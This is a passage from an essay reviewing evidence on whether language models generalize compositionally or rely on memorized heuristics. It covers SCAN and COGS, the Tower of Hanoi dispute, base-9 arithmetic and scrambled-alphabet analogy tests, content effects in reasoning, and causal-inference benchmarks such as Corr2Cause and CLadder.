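The resemblance to people is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lake and Baroni deliberately included these kinds of mistakes in the training data. It is more important that an ordinary transformer, with no built-in symbols, could learn the rules of a new language from so few examples. That counts against the prediction that such networks must fail. But the network still got every answer wrong on SCAN commands that required longer answers than those in training, and on the three structural kinds in COGS.

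Goodale and Mascarenhas (2023) and Woydt and colleagues (2025), whose work Millière and Buckner summarize, showed that the trained network also fails on trivial variations of structures it has learned. Its answers depend on arbitrary details, such as which label goes with which meaning, and it can't handle more repetitions than its training included. These critics conclude that it has learned a sophisticated form of pattern matching.

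Part of this disagreement is about what the network was supposed to achieve. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an architecture that makes systematicity inevitable, while Lake and Baroni wanted to match people, who are not perfectly systematic either. The two sides could settle the rest by testing people on the critics' variations. Someone who can repeat a circle three times can presumably repeat it five times. A network that can repeat it three times but not five is behaving as the heuristics account predicts. On the competence account, it understands these miniature languages only within the range of its training.

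### Longer and deeper problems

A test can also combine familiar parts in familiar ways but require more steps. In one version of SCAN, the training answers had up to 22 actions and the test answers had 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. When Lake and Baroni stopped the networks from ending their answers too early, the best network's score rose to 60.2%, so many of the errors came from ending too early.

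COGS contains a similar test with nested clauses. Networks trained on sentences with up to two levels of nesting ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced") scored almost nothing on sentences with three to twelve. Wu and colleagues suspected that length was the obstacle, because deeper sentences are also longer and need higher variable numbers. When they joined training sentences end to end, which made the examples longer without adding nesting, the networks handled new depths far better than any earlier published system. The original failure was therefore weak evidence about whether networks can learn nesting.

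People also have trouble with depth. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" on first hearing. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed such failures to limited memory and attention, because people do better with more time or pencil and paper. This suggests a way to test why a language model fails on long problems. If it has learned the method and only lacks room to work, giving it more room should help.

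In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested models on problems that require many dependent steps, such as multiplying large numbers. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers about 4% of the time. The researchers also trained GPT-3 further on a very large number of smaller multiplications, in some cases with the working written out. It became nearly perfect on the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. They then drew each problem as a graph of its intermediate steps, such as one-digit products, carries and sums. Correct answers were more common when large parts of a problem's graph had already appeared in the training data.

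A steep fall in accuracy doesn't show by itself that a model lacks the method. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting *n* steps right is

P(all correct) = *p*ⁿ

If each step is independently correct with probability *p* = 0.99, a 10-step calculation is entirely correct 90% of the time and a 100-step one 37% of the time. A careful clerk who knows long multiplication would show the same kind of decline. *Faith and Fate* gives stronger evidence of heuristics by linking success to familiar pieces of the calculation, since a clerk's slips wouldn't depend on which pieces the clerk had seen before.

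### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models, which GPT-4 was not, on puzzles whose length the researchers could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 discs need 7 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767.

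On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On puzzles of medium length the reasoning models were ahead, and beyond some length both kinds scored zero. Two further findings seemed especially damaging. As the puzzles approached that length, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Supplying the solution method in the prompt also barely helped. Performance varied between puzzles in a way that length couldn't explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle that takes eleven. The Tower of Hanoi is much more common on the web, so this difference favours the memorization and heuristics accounts.

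Lawsen answered within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen objected that the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles have no solution. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs of travellers can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet the Apple group had scored models as failing when they didn't find a way. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and they wrote one. Lawsen later said the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but its point about unsolvable puzzles is mathematically correct.

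The output limit explains less. The models were already failing at ten discs, which take 1,023 moves, and a list of that length fits easily into the 64,000 tokens they had. The program isn't strong evidence that the models understand the puzzle either, because many programming textbooks contain solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, and a model that had memorized one would also have passed.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the matter by having models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The models still began to fail at around eight discs. When the researchers removed the unsolvable river crossings, models solved versions with more than a hundred pairs. Of Apple's two most striking failures, the river-crossing one was therefore largely an artifact, and the Tower of Hanoi one was partly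 real. The Tower of Hanoi failure is still hard to interpret, because a model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish only 36% of ten-disc puzzles. Occasional slips could therefore account for many failures, but not for the models' reduced effort or their failure to use the method they had been given.

### Scale, training coverage and tools

In one study, larger models did much better on new combinations, but combinations whose parts interact remained harder, as we would expect if the heuristics account is right. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained seven transformers, the largest with 88 million parameters, to turn one grid of numbers into another by shifting rows and columns and rotating small blocks. These moves interfere with one another, so a model has to work out which sequence produces the target. On ordinary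 new puzzles, the score rose from 26% for the smallest model to 80% for the largest. On puzzles in which moves partly cancelled or hid each other's effects, it rose from 16% to 55%, and the largest model solved only 16% of the longest ones. The gap also appeared when the solutions were no longer than those in training. All seven models are tiny by the standards of 2026, so much larger ones might still outgrow the difficulty.

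The evidence on scale is less clear for ready-made language models. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested whether models know how adjectives combine with nouns. For example, a red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. Larger versions often did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse, although the models' internal states consistently carried information about the right answer. These were older open models with at most 14 billion parameters. On the elephant test, several also scored exactly what a model would get by giving the same answer to every question, if half the items are true. Those scores may reflect a problem with the question format rather than with adjectives.

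A second line of work concerns how much the training data already covered. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple text operations, such as "keep only the vowels", "sort" and "return the most common letter". Some different sequences do the same thing. For "banana", keeping the vowels and then returning the most common letter gives "a", and so does the reverse order. Models trained only on final answers seemed to handle new sequences, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed every test sequence that was equivalent to one in training. Models that wrote out intermediate results were also less accurate when operations appeared in unfamiliar positions or next to unfamiliar neighbours.

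These findings give supporters of the heuristics account a definition of "near the training data" that doesn't depend on the test result. They also mean that some earlier successes were on combinations that only seemed "unseen". However, Pruthi and colleagues used a very strict standard, treating two sequences as equivalent if the sequences agreed on as few as 1% of inputs. Their hardest test therefore excludes even sequences only loosely related to the training examples.

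The order of the parts can also matter. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that reuses its layers to chain two facts, for example to work out the year Barack's wife was born from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". After very long training, it could chain facts it had never seen combined. When it was then taught new facts, it could often use one as the first link of a chain but not as the second, so what it had learned was narrower than the rule "look up one fact, then look up the next".

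Nobody outside the developer knows what a commercial model's training data covered. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) avoids this difficulty by showing the model every example and asking for a program that reproduces them. The 16 examples map four-letter strings to 4 × 4 grids, and each letter controls four cells. A program scores 100 if it treats each letter separately and 0 if it captures none of this structure, for example because it lists every example. The reasoning model o3-mini averaged 96 when each letter controlled a row, 27 when it controlled a column, and less than 1 when it controlled four scattered cells. Its programs for the scattered cells were almost always correct, but only because they did little more than list the examples. The rule has the same form in all three cases, so a model that had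 grasped that form should have done about equally well on each. People may also find rows easier, and testing them would show how much of the drop is specific to the model. The models in this experiment date from 2024 and early 2025.

Many current models work with tools, their nearest equivalent to pencil and paper. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied a system that keeps a long text in a file outside the model. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of a language model and combines the answers. They trained this system on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Its scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with its scores on the short ones. The same model without the file and the code also improved on short tasks, but much less of the improvement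 carried over to long ones.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network can't gain memory without changing its connections, and so can't have an ability that extends to problems of any length. A file and a program add memory without changing the network. A supporter of the competence account should judge the whole system, which succeeds on problems far longer than those it practised on. A supporter of the heuristics account can answer that each copy of the model receives only a short and familiar kind of input, and that ordinary code does the combining. Fodor and Pylyshyn could add that the system is partly a traditional computer, as their dilemma predicted. But the model wrote the code, and had learned from short tasks how to divide up the long ones.

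## Testing familiar tasks with changed rules

Outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data, but they can guess which conventions dominate it. Nearly all written arithmetic uses base 10, and nearly every alphabet in English text begins with a, b, c. A changed-rule task alters one such convention in a familiar task, so that the memorized answer is wrong. Someone who understands addition can still add in a different base, though perhaps more slowly, but a system that relies on stored answers, or on rules that hold only under the usual convention, should make mistakes.

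The test requires scores on the ordinary task, the changed task, and a comprehension check, which is an easier question that shows whether the model has taken in the new convention. Without the check, a model that overlooked the instruction would look the same as one that couldn't carry it out. Millière and Buckner note that sceptics rely heavily on failures at changed tasks, because a sharp drop in performance after a superficial change suggests that the earlier success depended on familiarity with the task.

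### Addition in base 9

In base 9 the digits stop at 8, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62:

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The answer is 100.

Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9², which is written as 100 in base 9. The memorized answer, 89, isn't a possible numeral in base 9, which has no digit 9.

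In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit sums in each of five bases. When it answered directly, it got 100% right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. Asking it to think step by step raised the base-9 score only to 38.6%. To check whether GPT-4 understood the bases, they also asked which number comes after a given one. It was right 90% of the time in base 9, so it had mostly grasped the convention even though it usually failed to add with it.

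Addition was one of 11 tasks. The table gives GPT-4's percentage of correct answers on six of them when it reasoned step by step.

| Task | Change | Ordinary | Changed | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Work out the result of a program | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
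| Place objects by compass directions | Compass rotated by 90° | 98.0 | 24.0 | 100 |
| Find the fingering for a guitar chord | Lowest string tuned down | 42.5 | 25.8 | 100 |
| Draw an object with code | Object upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 99.0 |

The check mattered most for the weaker models. An early version of Claude scored 99.8% in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9, but it got less than half of the check questions right, so it may not have understood what base 9 was. The pattern had exceptions. Google's PaLM-2 placed objects slightly better with the compass turned 180° (91%) than with the ordinary one (84%), while GPT-4 dropped from 98% to 9% with the same change.

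Wu and colleagues call these tasks "counterfactual", a name that can mislead. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that they differ from asking what would have happened if a past event had gone differently, because the question states the new base and the solver has no hidden fact to infer.

### Whether the changed task is simply harder

A supporter of the internal-model account can object that base 9 may be harder than base 10 for anyone, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 has one more digit symbol than base 10. Similarly, a musician naming a note of a tune in an unusual key may need two steps, first recalling the note in the usual key and then shifting it.

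Base 8 and base 9 should be about equally hard for someone who understands what a base is, but programmers use base 8 and hardly anyone uses base 9. Answering directly, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. It also did better in base 16, which programmers use too, than in base 11. The heuristics account predicts these gaps, and difficulty can't easily explain them. Similarly, on the guitar task, GPT-4 did best with the altered tuning that guitarists use most.

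Results with worked examples support the same conclusion. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, one example raised its score in base 8 from 60% to 97%, but in base 9 from 39% to only 48%. With sixteen examples, the base 9 score was still only 88%. A system that represented the base as a variable would need very few examples. The slow improvement in base 9 resembles what Lake and Baroni saw when they gradually added "jump" commands to their network's training.

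*Reasoning or Reciting?* also makes a weaker argument. As the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 83% in base 10, but from 39% to 15% in base 9. Wu and colleagues take the difference as a sign of memorization in base 10, because extra length shouldn't matter much to a system that has stored the answers. But a system that used the same method in both bases, less reliably in base 9, would also decline faster there. If it got each column right 62% of the time, independently, it would score about 38% with two digits, 24% with three and 15% with four. GPT-4 actually scored 39%, 32% and 15%. An unreliable method therefore explains the decline about as well as a lack of stored answers does. The internal-model account still doesn't explain why the method should be so much less reliable in base 9 than in base 8.

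Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum, and they did not conclude that the models only recite. The models scored above chance on most of the changed tasks, and versions of a task that were harder under the usual rule also tended to be harder under the changed one, so some of the ability carried over. All four models they tested predate reasoning models, so the scores shouldn't be taken to describe current systems.

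### The dispute over letter-string analogies

If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? Most people answer "i j k m". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed puzzles like this as a simplified setting for studying analogy. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 these puzzles and other analogy problems, including grids of digits with a missing entry. GPT-3 matched or surpassed people in most settings, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired an ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) later confirmed the grid results with Mixtral, a model whose weights are public.

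Critics suspected that the training text contained too many similar puzzles. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) therefore used made-up alphabets, created either by moving 2 to 20 letters or by replacing letters with symbols. In one alphabet, "b" and "u" trade places. If "a u c" changes to "a u d", then "s t b" should change to "s t v", because "v" now follows "b". A solver who reverts to the ordinary alphabet would answer "s t c".

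On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while three GPT models did worse with the changed alphabets, especially with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. Yet the models could usually give the next letter in a new alphabet, so they could follow the changed order. People also did badly on problems that combined several complications, such as a reversed order and irrelevant letters in between. On the hardest of these, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%. The alphabet made little difference to people or models on the combined problems.

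The digit grids gave a cleaner contrast. In the original version, the missing entry is always in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved the missing entry to a random position in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another.

| Solver | Original | Gap moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 beat people on two of the three versions, which counts against the idea that it had merely memorized grids of digits. But it failed an additional third of the problems when the gap was moved, although it could identify where the gap was. The gap's position doesn't affect the rules of the grid, but it determines whether the answer comes at the end of the text, where a network trained to continue text always has to produce its answer. This may explain the drop.

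Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to their critics in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to convert each letter to its position in an unfamiliar list. Language models of the time counted badly. GPT-4 gave the correct distance between two letters in the scrambled alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

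They then gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. It used code to look up the positions of the letters without being told to, and its accuracy rose to the human level. When Webb and colleagues told the same system not to run code, it got 22.5% right, almost exactly the score of ordinary GPT-4. Nine of its errors in the 2024 experiment came from ten problems that required extending a sequence in steps of two letters. GPT-4 had used code to measure the steps only in the tenth problem, which it got right.

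This is a good example of removing a demand unrelated to the ability under test, and it shows that GPT-4 could find the abstract rule once a program did the counting. But difficulty with counting doesn't explain all of the earlier results. Finding the next letter in a printed list takes no counting, and the models in Lewis and Mitchell's study could do it. Difficulty with counting also doesn't explain why moving the gap in a grid should matter. The program also turned an unfamiliar problem about letters into a familiar one about numbers, which a supporter of the heuristics account would expect to help. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 did the recasting itself.

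"Human level" was also a modest standard here. GPT-4 with code solved 70 of the 120 problems in the 2024 experiment. It failed all 20 problems that required repairing a faulty sequence, but 16 of its answers followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example. Sorting problems have the same ambiguity. If "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", the rule may be to sort the letters by the new alphabet or just to swap the second and fourth letters. People also make many such errors, which suggests that a wrong answer here often reflects a different guess about the rule.

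Most recently, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026, *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*) gave five current models 1,200 problems each from the same collection. Half the problems used steps of one letter and half used steps of two.

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
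| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People in the earlier study scored 51.5% with steps of two. Long and colleagues did not test the models on the ordinary alphabet, so we don't know how far most of the models' scores dropped. GPT-5.4 can't have lost more than a point, because it scored 99.2% on the scrambled alphabet. The gap that started the dispute has vanished in the best of these models. It may persist in the others, though some of their errors could be reasonable readings of an ambiguous example. Most of them found it hard to repair a sequence. With steps of two, Qwen scored 3% and GLM scored 7% on this task, but the scoring accepted only the intended answer.

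Contamination could have affected all five results, because the scrambled alphabet and its problems have been on the web since 2023 and every problem used that one alphabet. In 2024 Webb and colleagues repeated their test with a freshly scrambled alphabet and found almost the same performance. Doing this with GPT-5.4 would take an afternoon and would show whether contamination affected its score.

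### Word problems and ciphers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied a milder version of the test to school mathematics in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned questions from a popular benchmark into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Scores varied across these versions and fell when only the numbers changed. The researchers also added clauses that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but several models subtracted the five small ones. Such clauses lowered scores by up to 65%, and even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did clearly worse with them.

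The two findings support different conclusions. Changing the numbers doesn't change the method, so a drop in accuracy suggests contamination or a method tied to particular numbers, unless the new numbers also make the sums harder. Errors caused by the extra clause are more ambiguous. A model following a narrow rule about school problems would subtract after the word "but". However, such problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so a pupil might also wonder whether the small kiwis count. To tell these explanations apart, one could give pupils the same problems, or tell the model beforehand that some details may be irrelevant. If the errors disappear after the warning, they came from misjudging what to calculate rather than from faulty arithmetic.

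Another kind of test keeps the rule the same and varies how common the correct answer is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. Decoding is mechanical, so the content of the message shouldn't affect accuracy. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words, but 13% when it was an unlikely one.

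Some influence of this sort is compatible with understanding the cipher. A person who has decoded most of a smudged message will guess the rest from what makes sense, which works better on ordinary sentences. But GPT-4 had a clean message and a fixed rule, and it often replaced a correct but odd word with a more probable one. When the same group tested o1, it did much better than GPT-4 but was still more accurate on likely messages, and it wrote longer reasoning for unlikely ones. Part of the difficulty therefore appeared as longer reasoning instead of lower accuracy, and a test that records only the final answer would miss it.

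### False-belief stories

Ullman's transparent popcorn bag is also a changed-rule task, because making the bag transparent changes very few words of the story but reverses the answer.

Kosinski built this kind of change into his forty tasks. Each task included a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character knows the truth, for example because someone tells him, and reversed versions of all four. A model got credit for a task only if it answered correctly on all eight. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies. A model that always said the character believes the label would have scored zero. Since the stories were new, Kosinski's result is better evidence than GPT-4's human-level score on the published stories used by Strachan and colleagues. It still doesn't show that the model represents beliefs, because rules about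 who saw or heard what might be enough for short stories of a standard form.

Ullman's variations lacked a comprehension check, so GPT-3.5 might have lacked the information that people can see through a transparent bag, or had it and failed to use it. Pi and colleagues in effect supplied this check when they spelled out what the change implied, and many of the errors disappeared. If a model answered, when asked, that the character can see the popcorn, but still predicted that he would expect chocolate, that would be stronger evidence against the internal-model account, because the model would have had the relevant fact and given the stock answer anyway.

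### Whether people do worse too

The main reply to all this evidence is that people also reason less well about unfamiliar or unbelievable things, and nobody concludes that people don't understand logic. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested the comparison with three kinds of newly written problem and several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of PaLM 2.

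In the easiest kind of task, people and models made a simple inference, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. Both did well, whether or not the premise was true. In the second kind, they judged whether an argument was valid. One example was that all students read and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. This is invalid because the readers who write essays might not be students, but people often accept it. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes "some students are professors". The models had the same bias towards believable conclusions.

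The third was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its back. The correct choice is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people choose D and 3. People do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show drinks and ages. In an earlier study, even mathematicians got fewer than half of the abstract versions right. The models in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment also did better with realistic rules, and the large ones outperformed the human participants overall.

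So a lower score on strange content doesn't by itself show that a system can't reason. In the earlier table, GPT-4 lost 16 points when Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense, but people might lose as many.

The reply doesn't extend to every changed-rule task. Lampinen and colleagues changed what the problems were about, and the bias comes from people's beliefs about those subjects. People have no beliefs about the order of an invented alphabet that could make an answer seem true, and their performance in Lewis and Mitchell's study held steady when the alphabet was reordered. Wu and colleagues suspected that people given enough time would cope with the changed rules, but they didn't test this. Their guess is plausible for base 9 after some practice.

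Similar drops can also have different causes. On the Wason task, people tended to pick the two cards mentioned in the rule, while the models more often picked a card that the rule didn't apply to, such as F, though how often they did so depended partly on the scoring method. Lampinen and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the models' bias towards believable conclusions. The models may have learned it by imitating people who have it, or people and models may both pick it up because believable conclusions are usually true. If the models learned it by imitation, the resemblance is poor evidence that they reason like people.

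### Which drops separate the accounts

The raw size of a drop says little, because the changed task may be harder for everyone. A better measure subtracts the human drop:

excess drop = (model's ordinary score − model's changed score) − (people's ordinary score − people's changed score)

When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap in the digit grids, GPT-4 lost 33.3 points and people gained 5.6, so the excess drop was 38.9 points. When they replaced the digits with symbols, GPT-4 lost 1.8 points and people lost 1.1, so the excess was 0.7. The heuristics account predicts a large excess wherever the change takes the model outside its narrow rules. The internal-model account predicts an excess near zero if the model represents the rule that changed, apart from any drop caused by demands, such as counting, that are harder for machines. The measure is unreliable when a score is close to 100% or to chance,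 because such a score has little room to move.

Wrong answers are often more informative than scores. If a model has trouble counting in an alphabet with "b" and "u" exchanged, its errors should be near misses in the new alphabet, such as "s t w" instead of "s t v". If it falls back on what was most common in its training data, it should answer "s t c", which is correct in the old alphabet. In the base 9 problem, the answer that would suggest this fallback is 89. Reporting only a score, such as 40%, leaves out the evidence needed to distinguish these cases.

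A drop in accuracy that is larger for rarer conventions, as with bases 8 and 9, favours the heuristics account more than a drop of the same average size that is equal across all unfamiliar conventions. An equal drop could come from a general method that is slower and less reliable without practice, just as an experienced driver is clumsy for a while in a country that drives on the other side. Researchers can check for this by giving the model more room to reason, since someone who has the method but needs time would then improve. GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the scrambled-alphabet problems with steps of one at low reasoning effort, and 99.2% at high effort.

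If a model shows no drop, the best reply for a supporter of the heuristics account is that developers now train their models on so many puzzles with altered rules that altering a rule has itself become familiar. The same question arises for the ARC puzzles and disguised planning problems that figured in many predictions about language models. But a supporter who gives this reply has to concede that a procedure that works for any order of 26 letters is no longer a narrow rule in any useful sense, at least for alphabets. To keep the disagreement factual, the supporter also has to name in advance an alteration that is still far from the training data, such as a rule that somebody invents for the occasion, explains in a paragraph and tries on people first.

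## Testing causal and counterfactual questions

Testers can also make memorized answers useless by asking about causes and effects that no text describes. People ask at least three kinds of question about causes, and a model that can answer one kind may fail at the next.

### Three questions about chocolate

Countries that eat more chocolate tend to have more Nobel laureates for their size, probably because wealth contributes to both. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues turn this correlation into a toy model, which we can adapt to eight countries. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and its people like chocolate. It has many laureates if it is rich and has good universities. Eating chocolate has no effect on the number of laureates.

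| Countries | Taste for chocolate | Good universities | Chocolate | Laureates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rich | Yes | Yes | A lot | Many |
| 1 rich | Yes | No | A lot | Few |
| 1 rich | No | Yes | Little | Many |
| 1 rich | No | No | Little | Few |
| 4 poor | Varies | Varies | Little | Few |

How likely are many laureates when a country eats little chocolate? The answer depends on which question this is:

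- What do we see together? Six countries eat little chocolate and one of them has many laureates, so the answer is 17%.
- What would follow an action? If all eight countries banned chocolate, two would still have many laureates, so the answer is 25%.
- What would have happened otherwise? Take a country that eats a lot of chocolate and has many laureates. If it had eaten little, it would certainly still have had them, so the answer is 100%.

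The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks these as three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Answering the third question takes three steps:

1. Infer the background conditions. Only a rich country with a taste for chocolate and good universities fits what we know.
2. Change the cause. Set chocolate to "little" and leave wealth and universities alone.
3. Recompute the outcome. A rich country with good universities has many laureates.

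### The causal parrots hypothesis

Observational data can't generally answer questions at the second and third levels without further assumptions about causes. Zečević and colleagues point out that a language model, which only observes text, can still learn about causes because text often states causal facts. Someone can learn that air gets colder with altitude by taking measurements on many mountains or by reading it in Wikipedia.

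Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model gets a causal question right only when its training data contained the answer and repeating that answer was the best way to reduce its training error. They call such models "causal parrots". This is the memorization account applied to causes, and it predicts that models will fail wherever no training text states the causal fact. The researchers considered it infeasible to trace the facts through the training data, so they tested the models' answers instead.

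One of their own results is hard to reconcile with the conjecture. They described chains of causes among made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg and asked whether one caused another. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 couldn't have learned what a Quab causes from its training text, so it must have combined the statements in the question. A narrow rule for linking matching words would be enough to do that, so the heuristics account can still explain the result.

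Results on familiar causes are less informative. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) reported that language models were highly accurate at saying which variable is the cause in a collection of 108 pairs, such as altitude and temperature. The models saw only the variables' names, not the measurements in the collection. A model that only parrots its training text would do well on such pairs too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Zečević and colleagues make the same objection, and add that the collection's compilers don't guarantee its answers. One pair they mock, the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk, is more useful than they suggest. Few texts are likely to have discussed it, and anyone who knows that the protein content of milk can't affect the date can answer it.

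### Corr2Cause

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests causal inference without familiar causes. Each question in its benchmark, Corr2Cause, gives the correlations among two to six variables, with names like A and B, and a causal conclusion. The model's task is to determine whether the conclusion follows.

Suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and no hidden variable is involved. Under the benchmark's assumptions, A and B must both cause C, because if C caused them both, or lay between them in a chain, they would correlate with each other. Now suppose A and B do correlate, but the correlation disappears when we hold C fixed. Then C might cause both or lie between them, and we can't tell which from the correlations.

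Most of the proposed conclusions don't follow, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the valid conclusions and approves few invalid ones. Random guessing scored 20, GPT-4 scored 29, and the best of the 17 models, which was much smaller than GPT-4, scored 33.

These low scores are only weak evidence for the causal parrots hypothesis. The questions require a formal procedure that most people have never learned, so most people would probably do badly too. The results after further training are more informative. With about 200,000 examples to learn from, the best model reached 95, but its score fell to 55 when Jin and colleagues reworded the conclusions, and to 68 when they renamed the variables from A, B, C to Z, Y, X. Another model, GPT2-Large, fell from 94 to 32 after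 the renaming. Someone who had learned the procedure would do equally well with any letters, so these models had evidently learned something narrower. All of the models are from 2023 or earlier.

### CLadder with the names removed

CLadder, a second benchmark from 2023, contains about 10,000 yes/no questions across Pearl's three levels. Its designers generated each question from an explicit causal model, so they could compute the right answer. GPT-4 scored 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The questions give probabilities, but many also mention familiar things such as smoking and cancer, so a model might answer from general knowledge without using the numbers.

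Yu and Zhou (2026) checked this in *Caliper* by replacing "smoking" with "X₁", "cancer" with "X₂" and so on, leaving everything else the same. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers for five models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Level | Familiar names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| Intervention | 61.8 | 54.2 |
| Counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 |

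On questions about interventions, nine larger models lost 6.7 points on average with placeholders, almost as much as the small ones. The small models lost 21 points on stories about vaccines and 12 on stories about smoking, but improved on stories about water. Placeholders made almost no difference when the original question already used made-up words, so the placeholders themselves didn't cause the drop. The heuristics account predicted this pattern, in which models succeed where a common association happens to fit.

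The scores on association were already at the level of guessing and had little room to fall, so their steadiness is weak support for Yu and Zhou's argument that there was no general increase in difficulty. The models also had to answer immediately, without writing out any calculation, so the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning models that can work through the probabilities first.

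Larger drops on two other benchmarks, of up to 30 points, are harder to interpret. Those benchmarks have no list of causal variables, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. Even a person can't tell whether something broke without knowing what fell and what it landed on.

### Programs with a hidden variable

The programs in *Executable Counterfactuals* separate the third level from the second more cleanly. Each takes an input, x, and a hidden number, r. In one program, r is a whole number from 2 to 8. If x is above 15, the program returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

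Suppose a run with x = 20 returned 23. What would the same run have returned with x = 10? Only r = 3 could have produced 23, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. In the interventional version, the question states that r is 3, so the solver doesn't have to infer it from the output.

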